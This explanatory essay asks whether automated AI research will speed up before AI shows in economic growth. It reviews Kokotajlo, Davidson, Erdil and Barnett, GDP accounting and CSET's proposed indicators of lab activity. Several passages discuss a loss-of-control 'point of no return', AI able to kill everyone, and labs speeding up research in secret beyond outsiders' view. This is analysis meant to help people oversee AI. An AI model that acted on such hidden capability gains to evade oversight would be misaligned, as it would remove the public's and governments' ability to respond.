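In *Against GDP as a metric for AI timelines and takeoff speeds* (2020), Daniel Kokotajlo argued that growth figures might give no warning of his main concern, the "point of no return", when people lose most of their ability to reduce the risks from AI. Better AI could cause both this loss and faster growth, but they may require different capabilities and follow them after different delays. Anyone who expects the two to arrive together has to show that the capabilities and the delays are similar.

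He gave several reasons why growth could come later. AI has to do many ordinary jobs more cheaply than people to speed up the world economy, but a single system that guides a political faction could be worth a million dollars a day. Companies also need years to design products, test them and build factories, whereas Hernán Cortés conquered Mexico in two years. Rival superpowers might also keep their best AI off the market.

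Another of Kokotajlo's reasons is that if each generation of AI research tools quickly helps to build the next, several better generations may exist by the time the first has raised economic growth above 3%. In one of his scenarios, firms take years to put existing robots and driverless cars to use. AI research speeds up enormously in the meantime, and economic growth jumps from 3% a year to 300% without a period of 30% growth in between.

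Kokotajlo found a precedent in colonial history. By 1700 European powers ruled most of the Americas and dominated the oceans, but world economic growth did not clearly speed up until around 1850. He warned against relying heavily on such analogies, and conquest resembles AI research only loosely.

One objection is that AI can be economically useful in far more ways than it can cause a catastrophe, so some extra growth should come first. Kokotajlo replied that noticeably faster growth might require AI to take over 30% of human tasks, and that by then AI could plausibly do enough to cause a point of no return. He thought the point of no return could also come at the same time as faster growth, or years later.

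### Davidson's model of research and the economy

Davidson compared research and the economy in a single model. In his summary for Open Philanthropy, an American grant-making organisation, he starts with AI that could do 20% of all cognitive tasks, weighted by their economic value in 2020, and estimates how long AI would take to reach 100%.

Progress in the model depends on effective compute, which is the computing used in the largest training run multiplied by software efficiency. AI takes over a task once the largest training run passes that task's threshold of effective compute and there are enough chips to replace everyone who does the task. Davidson's best guess is that AI needs 10,000 times as much effective compute to do all the tasks as to do 20% of them.

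AI can raise output long before it can do everything. If it does half of all tasks, people can concentrate on the other half, which doubles output. Companies can then run many more copies of the AI, but the tasks that still need people limit the further gain to about fourfold. In general, if AI does a share *x* of the tasks, Davidson's best guess is that output rises by a factor between

1/(1 − *x*) and 1/(1 − *x*)³.

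The same formula applies to the amount of research done in a year. Davidson assumes that AI research is somewhat easier to automate than the rest of the economy. For example, when AI can do 20% of the economy's tasks, it might be able to do 40% of the tasks in AI research. Economic output would then rise by a factor of 1.25 to 2, and research by a factor of 1.7 to 4.6.

Equipment also limits the economy more than it limits research. Davidson guesses that unlimited AI workers with no additional equipment would raise GDP about sixfold and speed up research on computer chips about a hundredfold. These assumptions favour an early effect on research, so the model is not independent evidence for one.

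Davidson's model has almost no delay between AI becoming able to do a task and AI doing it. He counts AI as able to do a task only if organisations that made it a priority could profitably make the necessary changes within a year. Once AI meets that condition and there are enough chips, it takes over the task immediately, whether in a hospital or a laboratory. Davidson lists this lack of delay among the model's limitations. He expects the real delays to be small in AI research and chip production, because neither deals directly with the public, so they face fewer rules and less distrust.

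The missing delays change the order of events. The table gives the median results of his simulations.

| Years before AI could do all cognitive tasks | Time for software efficiency to double | Time for world output to double |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2.9 years | 21.1 years |
| 5 | 2.4 years | 8.4 years |
| 2 | 1.2 years | 2.4 years |
| 1 | 0.2 years | 0.7 years |

Between ten and five years before full automation, world output starts to double 2.5 times as fast, while software efficiency doubles only about 1.2 times as fast. Software efficiency grows by about 27% a year at the start of this period, so speeding it up noticeably takes a much larger push than speeding up an economy that grows by 3%. If the rest of the economy adopted AI as quickly as AI research did, AI's effect might therefore appear in economic growth first.

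Davidson thinks the model's growth rates for world output are too high because it leaves out delays. If the economy ran four years behind the model and research did not, then one year before full automation, output would take 8.4 years to double, while software efficiency would double about every ten weeks. This correction is rough, because a slower economy would also have less money to spend on chips. But it shows that the model supports an early effect on research only if other industries adopt AI much more slowly than laboratories do.

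Davidson's own expectations, which allow for delays, are close to Kokotajlo's. He expects a much shorter gap than the model predicts between AI actually adding $10 trillion a year to world output and AI becoming powerful enough to kill everyone. He thinks AI could plausibly become that powerful before it adds the $10 trillion.

### The case for broad automation first

Ege Erdil and Matthew Barnett expect economic growth to come first. They argued this in 2025 in Epoch AI's *Most AI value will come from broad automation, not from R&D*, where R&D means research and development in every field, including AI.

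Erdil and Barnett begin with how much research has contributed to growth. Between 1988 and 2022, American output per hour of work grew by about 1.9% a year. Research paid for by companies contributed about 0.2 percentage points of this, and they estimate that publicly funded research contributed about the same, which together makes about a fifth of the growth. About half of the growth came from giving workers more equipment, and much of the rest came from better management, learning on the job and the spread of existing knowledge.

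The United States invests about $5 trillion a year in capital, such as buildings and machines, and $1 trillion in private research. It also spends about 20 times as much on all labour as on research labour. Erdil and Barnett conclude that AI will create most of its value by doing ordinary work rather than research.

Their next premise is that a researcher's job requires many different abilities. They went through 14 tasks of medical scientists and judged that AI could do only six of them by reasoning alone. The others included handling toxic materials, preparing tissue samples and directing studies. AI that could do everything a researcher does could also do most other jobs, and would already have taken over many of the simpler ones.

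Erdil and Barnett also doubt that AI research could keep speeding itself up without more computing power for experiments. They therefore expect broad automation to come first, in waves that displace many workers and are obvious to the public.

The premise about researchers' abilities is weaker for AI research than for medicine. AI researchers do not handle toxic materials or tissue samples, and a laboratory can speed up research without automating anyone's whole job. Erdil and Barnett also point out that better programming tools had not dramatically accelerated science. That was reasonable in early 2025, but METR has since estimated that Anthropic's pace of progress doubled, mostly because of AI.

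The high pay of AI researchers is another reason to automate their work early. If the first AI able to replace a skilled worker costs $100 an hour to run, it is too expensive to replace a clerk who earns $25 an hour but cheap enough to replace a researcher who earns $250. Failed attempts also do little harm in AI research, whereas a surgeon has to get nearly every operation right.

The figures on past growth are more convincing, but they concern how large AI's effects will be, not which will come first. If AI doubled the pace of AI research in 2026, adding $10 billion to output, and then automated office work in 2033, adding $3 trillion, nearly all the value would come from broad automation, as Erdil and Barnett predict, but the effect on research would come seven years earlier. The two effects are also hard to separate, because the model that automated office work might not have existed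 by 2033 without the faster research.

An advance that adds little to GDP can also be important. A government may value a modest advance in AI, chip design or cyber weapons more than a large gain in retail, because the advance adds more to its military power. Competition between countries could therefore direct AI towards research even if using it in shops and offices offered higher economic returns.

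Davidson agrees with Erdil and Barnett that AI would initially add more to GDP by producing goods and services than by doing research in general. Doubling the inputs to production roughly doubles output right away, while doubling research only makes technology improve faster, which may take many years to benefit the economy.

### What reaches the growth figures

American output is roughly $32 trillion a year, or $8 trillion a quarter. Anthropic's revenue of $17.0 billion in the third quarter of 2026 was about 0.2% of quarterly output. If we guess that including other suppliers would triple this, AI revenue was about 0.6% of output.

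These percentages do not measure AI's contribution to GDP, because revenue is not value added. A firm's value added is the value of what it produces minus what it buys from other firms to make it. If a law firm pays $100 for AI and charges a family $1,000 for legal advice, GDP rises by $1,000, not $1,100, because the price of the advice already includes the AI. Anthropic's revenue likewise includes money it pays other companies to rent chips. But a customer may gain more from AI than it pays. If the $100 of AI lets the law firm sell $300 more advice, output rises by $300.

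AI's contribution to economic growth depends on how much AI revenue increases. Anthropic's revenue was about $15 billion higher in the first half of 2026 than a year earlier, while American output in half a year is about $16 trillion. If the whole increase had been American value added, it would have contributed about 0.1 percentage points to growth. An increase three times as large would have contributed about 0.3 points, which is hard to distinguish from normal variation in an economy that grows by about 2% a year.

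Managers have not noticed much of an effect either. Cunningham and colleagues cite a 2026 survey of more than 5,000 executives, nine in ten of whom said that AI had not affected productivity or employment at their firms in the past three years. On average, they expected AI to raise productivity by 1.4% and output by 0.8% over the next three years. The productivity gain is about 0.5% a year, a quarter of average productivity growth since 1988. Because the executives expected productivity to rise more than output, their forecasts also imply that their firms would need about 0.6% fewer hours of work.

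Investment in AI can affect growth figures much sooner. OpenAI has committed to spending about $50 billion on computing in 2026, about 0.16% of American GDP, and cloud companies build data centres to win such contracts. GDP includes construction as it happens, even if the finished data centre then goes unused for a year.

AI could raise measured growth while most firms still use it for very little, because building data centres adds to GDP. Data centres contain a lot of imported equipment, which statisticians subtract because GDP covers only domestic production. But cloud companies now spend hundreds of billions of dollars a year on data centres, so the amount left can still be large. If this investment rose by $300 billion in a year and imports supplied $180 billion of the increase, American output would rise by $120 billion, or nearly 0.4%.

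Faster research in a laboratory adds almost nothing to GDP at first. American statisticians have counted research as investment since 2013, but they value it mostly by its cost. If a laboratory spends $1 billion on research in a quarter and its AI agents double the number of useful findings, measured investment is still $1 billion. GDP rises further only when customers buy a better model and get more done with it.

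Suppose a laboratory's research speeds up in January and leads to a better model that goes on sale in September. If the hospital in the earlier example then takes fifteen months to adopt the model, it starts to benefit in December of the following year, almost two years after the research sped up.

Whether AI research speeds up before AI affects the economy depends on which economic effect we mean. Data-centre construction probably raised measured growth before anyone had good evidence that AI was speeding up a laboratory's research. If we mean higher productivity in the firms that use AI, the evidence from 2026 suggests that research sped up first, since METR found a large change at Anthropic while most executives reported none at their firms. But nobody has studied a hospital or an insurer as closely, and some hospitals and insurers may have changed more than their managers report or the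 productivity statistics show.

### What outsiders could watch instead

A government that relied on growth figures could learn very late that AI research had sped up. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), a review of forecasting methods, describes a case in which AI improves quickly inside laboratories but spreads slowly outside them. The economy would not be affected immediately, and outsiders would see little until a laboratory decided to release what it had built.

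The Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) at Georgetown University held a workshop on automated AI research in July 2025. In its report, published in January 2026, Toner and colleagues warn of "major strategic surprise", because research inside a company could speed up enormously in secret, with few visible effects until the resulting systems began to operate outside it. Participants disagreed about how likely this was, but most agreed that it was possible and that governments should prepare for it.

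They also disagreed about how soon automating AI research would affect the outside world. Some thought that AI good enough to automate AI research would be good at most other work too. Others thought it would need a lot of new data for each field, or slow trial and error in the physical world. In that case, large effects elsewhere would come some time after research was automated, which would give governments time to respond if they knew what was happening inside the laboratories.

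Toner and colleagues propose three kinds of indicators.

| What to measure | Examples | Advantage | Disadvantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| General abilities | Completing long tasks; handling messy tasks; learning new facts and skills while working | May improve before research becomes more automated | Hard to define, and only indirect evidence of automation |
| AI research skills | Engineering; running experiments; proposing ideas; setting strategy | Tests are repeatable and give numbers | Tests may not resemble real work, and are hard to design for ideas and strategy |
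| Activity inside laboratories | Research spending; hiring; the tasks staff give to AI; the tasks left for people; the gap between internal and public models; the pace of research; researchers' impressions | Reflects actual use | May change late, and may reveal trade secrets |

They consider three indicators both especially valuable and easy to collect now: the length of tasks AI can complete, the pace of AI research, and researchers' impressions. These impressions need checking, since the programmers in METR's first trial thought AI had made them faster when it had slowed them down.

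Other indicators are also hard to interpret. A longer gap between internal and public models could mean that a company is keeping a valuable research tool to itself, that safety tests are taking longer, or that it has too few chips to serve customers. Hiring may change too late to be useful, because AI could take over much of a company's research first. Toner and colleagues knew of no benchmark for proposing ideas or setting strategy, so outsiders might get little evidence about these tasks until shortly before AI could do all of AI research.

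Better data may not settle the disagreement about how fast AI research will speed up. People who expect slow progress can say that AI has so far automated only the easy tasks. People who expect fast progress can blame an AI system's failures on the software around it, which engineers may soon fix.

Companies release most of the information voluntarily. They may not want to pay to collect it, may want to protect trade secrets, or may select figures that attract investors. Toner and colleagues suggest that laboratories could give the government detailed information privately and publish a more general account. Participants disagreed about whether this should be compulsory. Some who had worked in government said that companies already shared information willingly and informally, and that a strict legal duty could lead them to let their lawyers decide what to share. Toner and colleagues also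 propose protecting employees who speak up, because most existing laws protect only people who report illegal conduct, and a laboratory can speed up its research in secret without breaking the law.
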